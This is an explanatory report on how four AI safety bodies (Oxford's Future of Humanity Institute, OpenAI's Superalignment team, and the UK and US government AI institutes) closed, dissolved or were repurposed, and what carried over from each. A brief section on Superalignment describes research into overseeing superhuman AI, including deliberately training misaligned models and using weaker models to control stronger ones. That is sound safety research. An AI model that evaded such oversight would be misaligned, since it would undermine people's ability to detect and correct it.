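# What Survives When AI Safety Institutions Close or Change Purpose

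## The four institutions and what counts as survival

AI safety institutions are organizations, or units within them, that study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most depend on a host, meaning the university, company or government department that employs their staff or controls their budget. Many also depend on a patron, a politician or executive who protects them inside the host. Between 2024 and 2026, four prominent institutions closed, broke up or changed purpose; two no longer exist, and two continue under new names. It is hard to judge how much was lost in each case because an institution is a payroll, a set of instructions, some signed agreements and a body of work, and any one of these can outlast the others.

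### The four bodies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 as a three-year project, hosted by the Faculty of Philosophy. Its philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risk of extinction, and AI became a main subject from about 2011. FHI's first funding came from what is now the Oxford Martin School, which gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Later funding came mostly from the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The staff grew from a director and three salaried researchers to about 40 people just before the pandemic. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written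 by one of FHI's researchers, gives the fullest account of the institute.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling future AI systems far more intelligent than people. Cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI both hosted and funded it, and publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites insiders who said the company never kept that promise. In May 2024 both leaders left within days of each other. The company then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

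Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its staff examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model. Staff pass their findings to the developers but cannot approve or ban anything, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hosts the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and public money funds it. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In October 2026 its scientists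 were testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as the AI minister confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The US AI Safety Institute (the US institute) grew out of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Its staff also test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the newest agreements are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute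 receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Closure, dissolution and repurposing

FHI's end was a closure, because the organization ceased to exist and no successor replaced it. OpenAI's case was a dissolution, in which a team ends and its host reassigns the members. The British and American institutes went through repurposing, in which a body continues to exist with a changed mandate and often a new name.

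Whether a body is closed, dissolved or repurposed largely determines where its people and resources can go. After a closure, anything that survives needs a new employer or funder. After a dissolution, the host keeps what it owned and any staff who choose to stay. Repurposing leaves the most room for carry-over, meaning staff, agreements, tools, money or authority that pass from the old body to its successor. It is also the easiest of the three to misjudge. Because the body still exists, outsiders may miss how much has gone, or may mistake a well-publicized renaming for a deeper change.

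The American case contains an example of each. Before June 2025 the institute's mission was to lead federal work on AI safety and trust. It was repurposed that month, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the testing of models for security risks but added new tasks, among them assessing foreign AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The later change to CAISSI altered the name but not the written mandate. It followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* explains that, for now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that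 federal law already calls AI. In late November 2026, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the June 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Some changes fit none of the three categories. FHI's largest team, which studied the governance of AI, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, before the rest of FHI closed. NIST also runs a consortium of outside partners alongside the US institute, with about 200 at its launch in 2024. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), the consortium dropped "safety" from its name and turned towards innovation and adoption, while promising to "continue some of its previous work". An institution can also lose its leader and continue to operate. *Chris Fall Steps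 Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported Fall's resignation after three months in office. Authority can also move out of an institution that remains in place. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to bring three senior CAISI officials into the White House while leaving the center in the Department of Commerce.

From 2005 to December 2026 the main events ran in this order:

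| Date | Body | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | FHI | Bostrom founds the institute at Oxford | Sandberg |
| 2017 | FHI | The Governance of AI Program starts | Sandberg |
| 2020 | FHI | The faculty freezes hiring and fundraising | Sandberg |
| 2021 | FHI | The governance team leaves and becomes independent | Sandberg |
| 2023 | US institute | Biden's executive order creates the institute | MeriTalk |
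| July 2023 | Superalignment | OpenAI announces the team | Kahn |
| November 2023 | UK institute | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | Eastern Eye |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI | Closure | Sandberg |
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolution | Kahn |
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute | Repurposing, as the AI Security Institute | UK government |
| 3 June 2025 | US institute | Repurposing, as CAISI | MeriTalk |
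| September 2025 | UK institute | Adam Beaumont replaces the founding director, Oliver Ilott | Transformer |
| April 2026 | US institute | A new director loses the post within days; a replacement follows | ABC News |
| 29 May 2026 | US institute | NIST announces the consortium's new name, without "safety" | The National |
| By June 2026 | US institute | New testing agreements with three developers | CDO Magazine |
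| July 2026 | US institute | Director Chris Fall resigns; NIST's director, Arvind Raman, becomes acting head | Bennet |
| 29 September 2026 | US institute | Executive order on the term "Super Intelligence" | White House |
| 12 October 2026 | US institute | The name CAISSI is in use; press reports of a plan to move three officials | CNA |
| October 2026 | UK institute | The minister confirms tests of the latest models | The Indian Express |
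| 8 November 2026 | US institute | Press reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and informally answers to a White House office | ABC News |

### A checklist for survival

Asking whether an institution "survived" invites a yes or a no, and neither is much use. Nine separate items are easier to check.

| Item | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Name | The title under which the body works |
| Mandate | The tasks its host has given it |
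| Authority | What it may decide or demand, and whom it answers to |
| Budget | Money it receives and is free to spend |
| Staff | The people who work there, leaders included |
| Agreements and access | The arrangements that let staff reach models, data and partners |
| Tools | Software, test sets, computing power and other equipment |
| Publications | Papers, test results and guidance that it releases |
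| Ideas | Concepts and methods that other people go on using |

A public laboratory that employs twenty chemists to test drinking water keeps its staff but loses its mandate if the government orders them to test petrol instead. The reverse happens if the government replaces all twenty but still has the laboratory test water. In either case, the laboratory "continues". The real cases come close to both versions. On the day OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, about 25 of its members still had jobs at the company, but the team that held the mandate was gone. In Washington, the June 2025 task list was still in force in late November 2026, though by then two directors had arrived and left within four months.

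The items also fail at different times, sometimes well before the official end. FHI held a large grant from 2018 but had little authority to use it. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. In 2022, two years before the closure, FHI's staff lost the ability to update their own website.

Agreements and access belong on one line of the list because an agreement is worth little without access. CDO Magazine reported that CAISI's earlier partnerships with developers continued in 2026 only after the parties renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. The UK institute said in a letter published in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The next month the minister announced tests of the latest generation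 of models. He did not claim that the arrangement was permanent, and told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Counterfactual survival

Jade Leung appears in a 2017 photograph of FHI's governance team in Sandberg's final report. By 2025 she was chief technology officer of the UK institute, and that August she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Another photograph in the report shows Jan Leike at a discussion of AI safety at FHI in January 2018, five years before he became co-leader of the Superalignment team. People who move from one institution to the next have clearly persisted, but the first institution doesn't necessarily deserve the credit. Leung might have reached the same post through another university or a think tank.

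Counterfactual survival is the part of what survived that would not exist if the institution had never been built. Suppose an institute closes and eight of its ten researchers are still working on AI safety three years later. If six of the ten would have been doing such work anyway, the institute's contribution to the field is two researchers, not eight. The same subtraction applies to papers, tools or agreements. Nobody can observe how many researchers would have done the work anyway, so that number has to be estimated by comparing them with similar people who never joined, or by arguing from what other opportunities existed at the time.

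Sandberg acknowledges that FHI "was not the only early actor" on many of its topics, and that outside associates often did most of the work of building a field. His narrower claim is that FHI gave researchers in new fields a stable home and a place to visit. Some of FHI's ideas would therefore probably have appeared without it, perhaps later or in a rougher form. An idea that arrives five years early still has a counterfactual effect, but the effect fades as others catch up.

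But the alternatives to an institution may themselves owe something to it. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Assuming that the Centre would have been there for FHI's people even without FHI would therefore understate what FHI did.

For the government institutes, the doubt is instead whether another public body could have done the same work. A researcher acting alone cannot sign a testing agreement on behalf of a state, so some public body was necessary, but not necessarily this one. Britain already had the National Cyber Security Centre, whose remit includes the security of AI, and it might have taken on part of the job.

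### What each kind of evidence can show

People who worked inside an institution know things that no document records, such as who refused a request and how often, but they also have reasons to justify themselves. Sandberg, who was a party to the conflict he describes, warns that his history "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Its admissions, for instance that FHI neglected university politics, deserve more trust than its complaints because they reflect badly on his own side. Kahn relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources, who feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. They agreed that the team never got the promised computing power but disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said that it grew worse after the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, and one said that it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

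Official texts are good evidence of dates, names and formal mandates, but not of what staff did afterwards. In the British press release of February 2025, the minister promised that the institute's work "won't change". According to the same release, the institute would drop bias and freedom of speech from its agenda and add a team on criminal misuse. Both statements describe intentions at the time, and only later budgets, hires and test reports can show which was closer to what the institute did.

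Press reports can correct official texts, but they need checking too. ABC News carried the report that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. A week later, NIST's list of news releases included a new CAISSI document on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. Both can be true if the center was still issuing guidance while withholding test results, which Congress had asked about in August.

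Career records are more reliable than recollections, but they overrepresent people who stayed visible. People who left AI safety to work at a bank or raise children are hard to trace, as are those who went into secret work. Transformer noted that Beaumont, who came to the UK institute from the intelligence agency GCHQ, has little online presence. The results also depend on the date from which careers are traced. By Sandberg's rough estimate, FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of the people it hired, so a list of the staff on its last day would miss most people who had worked there.

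A paper published after an institution has closed or changed may show only that someone finished work already under way. The UK institute issued its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, ten months after the renaming, and the report drew on two years of research, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Much of that research therefore predates the change.

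Finally, these four cases can't be used to estimate how often such institutions fail. Estimating a hazard rate, the chance that an existing institution ends within the next year, requires a full list of comparable institutions and the number of years each was at risk. These four were chosen because they closed or changed purpose, and institutions that did neither were left out, so the sample's failure rate is 100% whatever the true rate is. The cases can show how an institution ends and what survives, but estimates of the odds have to come from much larger groups of organizations.

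## Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

FHI still had money and willing donors when it closed. More than three years earlier, the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped allowing it to use them, and most of the dispute over the closure is about why.

### From Martin's gift to the freeze

In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for FHI's first three years. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, though *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) adds that Bostrom recalls no single turning point. Sandberg says Martin also spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford. The school Martin funded cut across the university's faculties and encouraged work that belonged to none of them.

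Martin died in 2013. His school funded FHI until 2015, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Over FHI's first eleven years, the school provided 60% of its money, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided 20% each. From 2017 the largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, an outside funder with no standing in Oxford's internal affairs. FHI's budget therefore grew many times over after it had lost its best-placed ally in the university.

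The new money also changed what the staff produced. In the early years they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize, partly because outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed them. They published 40 journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007. The pressure to write such papers eased once the grants came with few conditions. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told the journalist Tom Ough that philosophers count peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas at FHI "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough's November 2024 retrospective, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, is the fullest account by an outsider. He reports that by the end of the 2010s FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

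FHI and the Faculty each had grievances. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's staff counted 308 emails before they could spend it. They named the unit of administrative effort "the Oxford". The Faculty's complaints were just as petty. FHI people used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without filing risk assessments, and somebody forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the Faculty kept paying for. Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, later wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Several staff told Ough that relations grew worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

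The freeze on hiring and fundraising came next. Sandberg dates it to 2020 and Ough to late 2020. Both dates fit the account of a former employee who posted online as jtm. jtm received a job offer in late 2020, but FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two-year posts, tried to recruit in January 2021 and could not. Another commenter suggested that this was just Oxford's university-wide hiring pause during the pandemic. jtm replied that the freeze applied specifically to FHI, and that the Global Priorities Institute, a research group in the same faculty and offices, kept recruiting long afterwards.

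### How a freeze ends an institute that has money

FHI's researchers were Oxford employees and its grants went into an account within the Faculty, so donors could fund jobs there, but only the university could create them. FHI's largest gift depended on this arrangement more than most. Of the £13.3 million announced in October 2018, the donors committed £6 million at once and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff, as the Oxford Martin School reported at the time. If FHI could not recruit, it could not spend much of the £6 million and presumably had no claim on the rest.

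The hiring freeze shrank FHI because the institute hired people for only two or three years at a time. Suppose that 40 people hold three-year contracts, that about 13 of these end each year, and that the institute renews three in ten, in line with Sandberg's estimate. Roughly nine people then leave each year. Normally nine new hires would replace them, but under a freeze nobody does, and after three years only 12 of the 40 remain, without any dismissals or shortage of money. FHI's actual decline was less regular because the Faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

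Departures also lead to more departures, because the people who process visas, contracts and expenses leave too. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that June. The Faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

The ban on fundraising removed FHI's remaining option, which was to attract new grants that might justify new posts. In April 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant for the Research Scholars Programme, but the programme had still taken on no new scholars when jtm wrote about it. Similarly, in the first months of the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid forecasting project at FHI, found a philanthropist willing to pay for its expansion. The grant would have partly paid for outside software engineers, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult, and the expansion never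 happened.

The donors could still have paid the same people to work somewhere else. FHI's governance team made that move when it left Oxford in 2021, but the remaining staff were reluctant to give up their connection with the university.

### The last three years

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. His letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". jtm quotes a letter, evidently the same one, that blames FHI's inability to hire or raise funds on an "unreasonably bad relationship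 with the faculty".

The Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, and jtm never heard the result. Meanwhile, senior staff considered leaving Bostrom in charge of research and hiring a chief executive to run everything else. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, and they held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. They asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but by the staff's account the request was badly received. An American foundation asking the university to loosen its control was in a weaker position than Martin, who had been able to make FHI's case as Oxford's largest benefactor. None of the plans succeeded. Staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough reports no evidence of this.

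On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to make the email public. In it he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him, began an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August its representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

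Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned that the institute was closing in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that the news was a relief, since he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out".

### What Sandberg's report admits and leaves out

According to Oxford's research repository, Sandberg's final report arrived there on 12 April 2024, four days before the closure. FHI published the report. Sandberg wrote it with advice from others who had worked at the institute, and he quotes Bostrom and one unnamed colleague at length, but he describes it as his own perspective. The Faculty did not contribute to it.

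Most of the 92 pages in Sandberg's report cover FHI's research and public work. The few pages on lessons begin with what he thinks went well, above all the habit of working on subjects years before they became fashionable or easy to fund. That takes stability, so he would prefer long-term funding with few restrictions on topic to a larger sum without those qualities. He also credits the mix of disciplines, and administrators who understood the research well enough to contribute. The best of them joined discussions and helped write papers.

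Under failures, he puts university politics first: "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality". He writes that FHI and the Faculty needed a shared interest, and that both needed to recognise it. He admits to "serious missteps" in messages to other parts of Oxford, where readers interpreted them in ways FHI's staff had not foreseen, and he recommends finding friendly people inside the host institution who can translate. Finally, he writes that a small group can run on informal habits but a group of 40 needs structure and delegation, and in his opinion FHI "somewhat failed" to make the change.

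Sandberg advises anyone founding another FHI to start from the important topics and the right people, tolerate eccentrics, hold few planning meetings, use short renewable contracts and avoid strict demands for credentials. The unnamed colleague doubts that this advice amounts to a recipe, and thinks an administrator who copied the structure without the people and the intellectual culture would be practising a cargo cult. Sandberg also finds some consolation in the fact that FHI "did not live past its time", whereas some organizations lose their purpose and keep spending money that others could use better.

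Two parts of Sandberg's advice are hard to reconcile with FHI's history. He lists playing down organizational politics among the things that made FHI what it was, but a page earlier he calls the neglect of politics its chief failure. He notices the tension and warns against ignoring institutional politics, but he doesn't explain how a director can protect researchers from the host's demands while keeping the host content. Someone has to spend hours on that relationship, and by Cotton-Barratt's account FHI's director would not. Sandberg also recommends short contracts, because dismissing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible". These contracts did let FHI take chances on unusual people, but they also meant that the Faculty could empty the institute by waiting for them to expire.

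Sandberg's account of the final years describes "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but omits Cotton-Barratt's letter, the 1996 email and Bostrom's suspension. A reader who had only the report would not know that the director was barred from his own institute for about seven months of its last full year. The public closure notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty and has the same omissions. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, posted the notice, so it gives the institute's side and is not independent confirmation.

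### The explanations and the dates

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with a short statement saying that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Bostrom says officials told him more specifically that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. When he asked whether the email had played a part, they said no. Oxford has not contradicted him, but this is still his account of a private conversation.

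Critics have offered other causes, many of which concern FHI's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure and maximize the good that a donation or a career does. The movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, owner of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that had criticized Bostrom since at least 2006, guessed in Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* that Bankman-Fried's disgrace "might have affected the University's attitude". The group also dismissed much of FHI's work as "pernicious ideologies".

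The two decisions to explain are the freeze of 2020 and the refusal to renew contracts in late 2023. Some proposed causes of the freeze can be ruled out because they came after it, but none of the proposed causes of the 2023 decision can be ruled out this way.

| Proposed cause | Date | Before the freeze? | Before the decision of late 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to FHI's ideas | From 2006 at the latest | Yes | Yes |
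| Administrative friction with the Faculty | Worse from 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Growth to about 40 staff | By late 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt's letter | August 2021 | No | Yes |
| Collapse of FTX | November 2022 | No | Yes |
| Publication of the 1996 email | January 2023 | No | Yes |

The collapse of FTX is the weakest explanation for the closure. Ough dates it to October 2022 and the company filed for bankruptcy in November, but by either date FHI had been unable to hire freely for about two years. The collapse did hurt FHI, whose staff had spent that summer travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning a large programme of philanthropy, and his fraud embarrassed people associated with him. But nobody has produced evidence that the collapse influenced the Faculty, and the suggestion in Biopolitical Times is presented only as a guess.

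The wider link to effective altruism explains little of FHI's closure either. The Global Priorities Institute shared some of FHI's funders and its building, but the Faculty let it hire, and it was still operating when Ough wrote in November 2024.

The email mattered more than its date suggests. It cannot have caused the freeze, and the university cleared Bostrom only months before the Faculty let the contracts lapse, which is evidence against the email having decided the matter. But it did practical damage, because Bostrom's suspension left FHI without anyone who could negotiate for it for most of 2023. Staff who asked the university about FHI's future during the suspension got no answer, because the university would discuss the subject only with the director, whom it had suspended. A healthy institute might have survived those months, but FHI had already lost much of its staff.

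Objections to FHI's ideas began early enough to have influenced the Faculty, but they hardly changed over time, so they cannot by themselves explain why it acted in 2020. The Center for Genetics and Society was already mocking Bostrom's thoughts on simulated universes in 2007, and eleven years later the Faculty accepted the largest donation in its history on his institute's behalf. More plausibly, as FHI's output moved away from conventional philosophy, the Faculty had less reason to put up with the work of hosting it. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

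The remaining explanations are friction and growth, which both peaked just before the freeze. The two sides agree about these more than their tone suggests. Oxford's stated reason, as Bostrom relays it, was that it lacked the capacity to run FHI, and Sandberg's explanation for the unspent grant also starts from the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring. They disagree about who was to blame. If FHI's people are right, a slow and rigid host brought down an institute whose donors might well have paid for extra administrators. On Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, FHI used up the Faculty's time and goodwill on matters that had nothing to do with its intellectual freedom.

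The Global Priorities Institute is the best available comparison, and it counts somewhat against FHI, because Oxford's bureaucracy should have stopped both institutes if it alone were fatal. But the two differed in more than their management. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric and easier for academics to recognize as philosophy, so it probably asked less of Oxford. jtm, who was not fond of FHI's leadership and left partly because of poor management, expected Bostrom and the Faculty to give "very, very different answers" about the root cause. The Faculty has never published its answer or the findings of its 2022 review. Without them, we can be fairly confident that a broken working relationship closed FHI, but much less confident about who was responsible.

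### What ended with the organization

FHI's concepts and most of its people carried on elsewhere, but some of what it had could not move, including its shared office. In Littlegate House, its home until the pandemic, researchers worked around a central room lined with whiteboards and left the more interesting notes up for days or weeks so that others could add to them. Sandberg recalls that he often failed to reach his desk because he got into a conversation on the way. The later office in Trajan House never quite matched this, and after the closure university staff forbade the building's other tenants to use the empty room.

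The mix of disciplines had depended on a shared office and a common employer. FHI's doctoral scholarships alone had brought in students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Former colleagues can still write papers together, but chance conversations between a zoologist and a philosopher are less likely once they work for different employers in different cities.

Leaving the university would also have meant losing the Oxford name. The name had mattered most at the beginning, when FHI had no track record and worked on questions that many academics found absurd. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked that the institute's superhero costumes blended in with the scholarly gowns. In the final years, staff still valued the name enough to hesitate over leaving, and while they stayed, they needed the Faculty's consent for every post.

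The power to hire was the first of these that FHI lost. FHI had used it to offer rare salaried posts with no teaching duties to people whose interests fitted no department, and the Research Scholars Programme had extended the offer to early-career researchers. FHI formally kept this power until April 2024, but it had lost most of it in practice by January 2021, when the programme tried to recruit its next group of scholars and could not.

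## How OpenAI's Superalignment team ended

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. It had staff, but according to people who knew its work, the company never gave it the computing power it had publicly promised. FHI, by contrast, had money that its host would not let it spend on staff.

### What the team was for

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2023 developers relied heavily on training models with people's ratings of the models' answers. Leike and Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that this method would fail with superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, because people could not reliably judge its work. They thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and gave themselves four years to solve the problem.

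The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human and run it on a vast scale. The researchers would first develop a training method for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, partly by using AI systems to help judge other AI systems. They would then automatically search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught the worst ones. The plan depended on a great deal of compute, or processing time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models, because AI systems were supposed to do much of the research.

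Leike wrote at the time that most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers had joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Other staff would keep working on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

### Reading the pledge

OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Several of those words are ambiguous, so the pledge did not necessarily mean a fifth of the company's computing power.

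"Secured" could mean only the chips that OpenAI was already using, or it could include chips on order. Kahn took it to mean the compute available at the time. "To date" limits the 20% to what the company had secured by July 2023. This limit was easy to miss, and the South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases.

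"Over the next four years" could have meant that OpenAI would reserve 20% of its 2023 capacity in each of those years. It could also have meant a fixed amount spread across all four, either as 5% each year or as 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team which OpenAI meant.

OpenAI also promised the computing power to work on superintelligence alignment, rather than to the team specifically. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted the computing power they used for alignment towards the total.

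Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had enough chips for 100 units of compute a year, and that its total then doubled annually, giving 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the four years. These are invented numbers, but they show how far apart the readings are:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
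| 20% of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year's 2023 capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives alignment research 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the first row, so the second row is the most generous reading that OpenAI's wording supports. In that row, the reserved compute starts at 20% of the company's total and falls to 2.5% by the fourth year, only because the rest of the company's compute grows.

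### What the team received

Kahn's unnamed sources said the team drew on OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, instead of the promised share. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects, called "flex" compute, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using weaker models to control stronger ones, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

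Whether OpenAI had broken its four-year pledge after ten months depends on how the pledge is read. If the team was due 20 units in the first year, OpenAI had broken it. If the team was due 5, the answer depends on how much it got, and the only published figure is second-hand. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute, which would be too little on this reading as well. Only on the reading in the last row would OpenAI not have broken the pledge, since it would have had until July 2027 to deliver most of the compute. But a company that intended this would presumably have told the team to plan for it.

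The evidence that the team was short of compute is better than the evidence of how much it lacked. Leike wrote under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports the anonymous accounts but gives no amount. Kahn's sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. Still, readers can't tell how much any of the sources knew about the company's budget. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the team's quarterly allocations, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

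### May 2024

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever played no part in directing the team after that, and that he had been the only person on it with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for compute. The team had therefore effectively lost his support about six months before he resigned. But one source said that the compute problems began at the outset, and if that is right, his influence may not have helped much even before November 2023.

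Sutskever announced his resignation in mid-May 2024. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as any person, that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike was openly critical when he explained his own resignation that Friday, 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's account of the team's last six months deserves more weight because he was still running it.

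Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company reassigned the other members only after both leaders had resigned, so the team might have survived, at least for a while, if Leike had stayed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him publicly and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". In the parts of their reply that Kahn quotes, they did not deny the shortage.

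### The case for integration

Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research division. Altman and Brockman explained in their reply to Leike that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less theoretical work on future ones.

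The argument for placing safety researchers with the people training a model is reasonable. They can catch faults while there is still time to change the training, whereas a separate team may learn of the faults only when the model is nearly finished. They can also use the project's chips instead of having to win a separate allocation every quarter. Superalignment's history supports this point, since it was a separate team that couldn't get enough compute even with a cofounder leading it and a public pledge of support.

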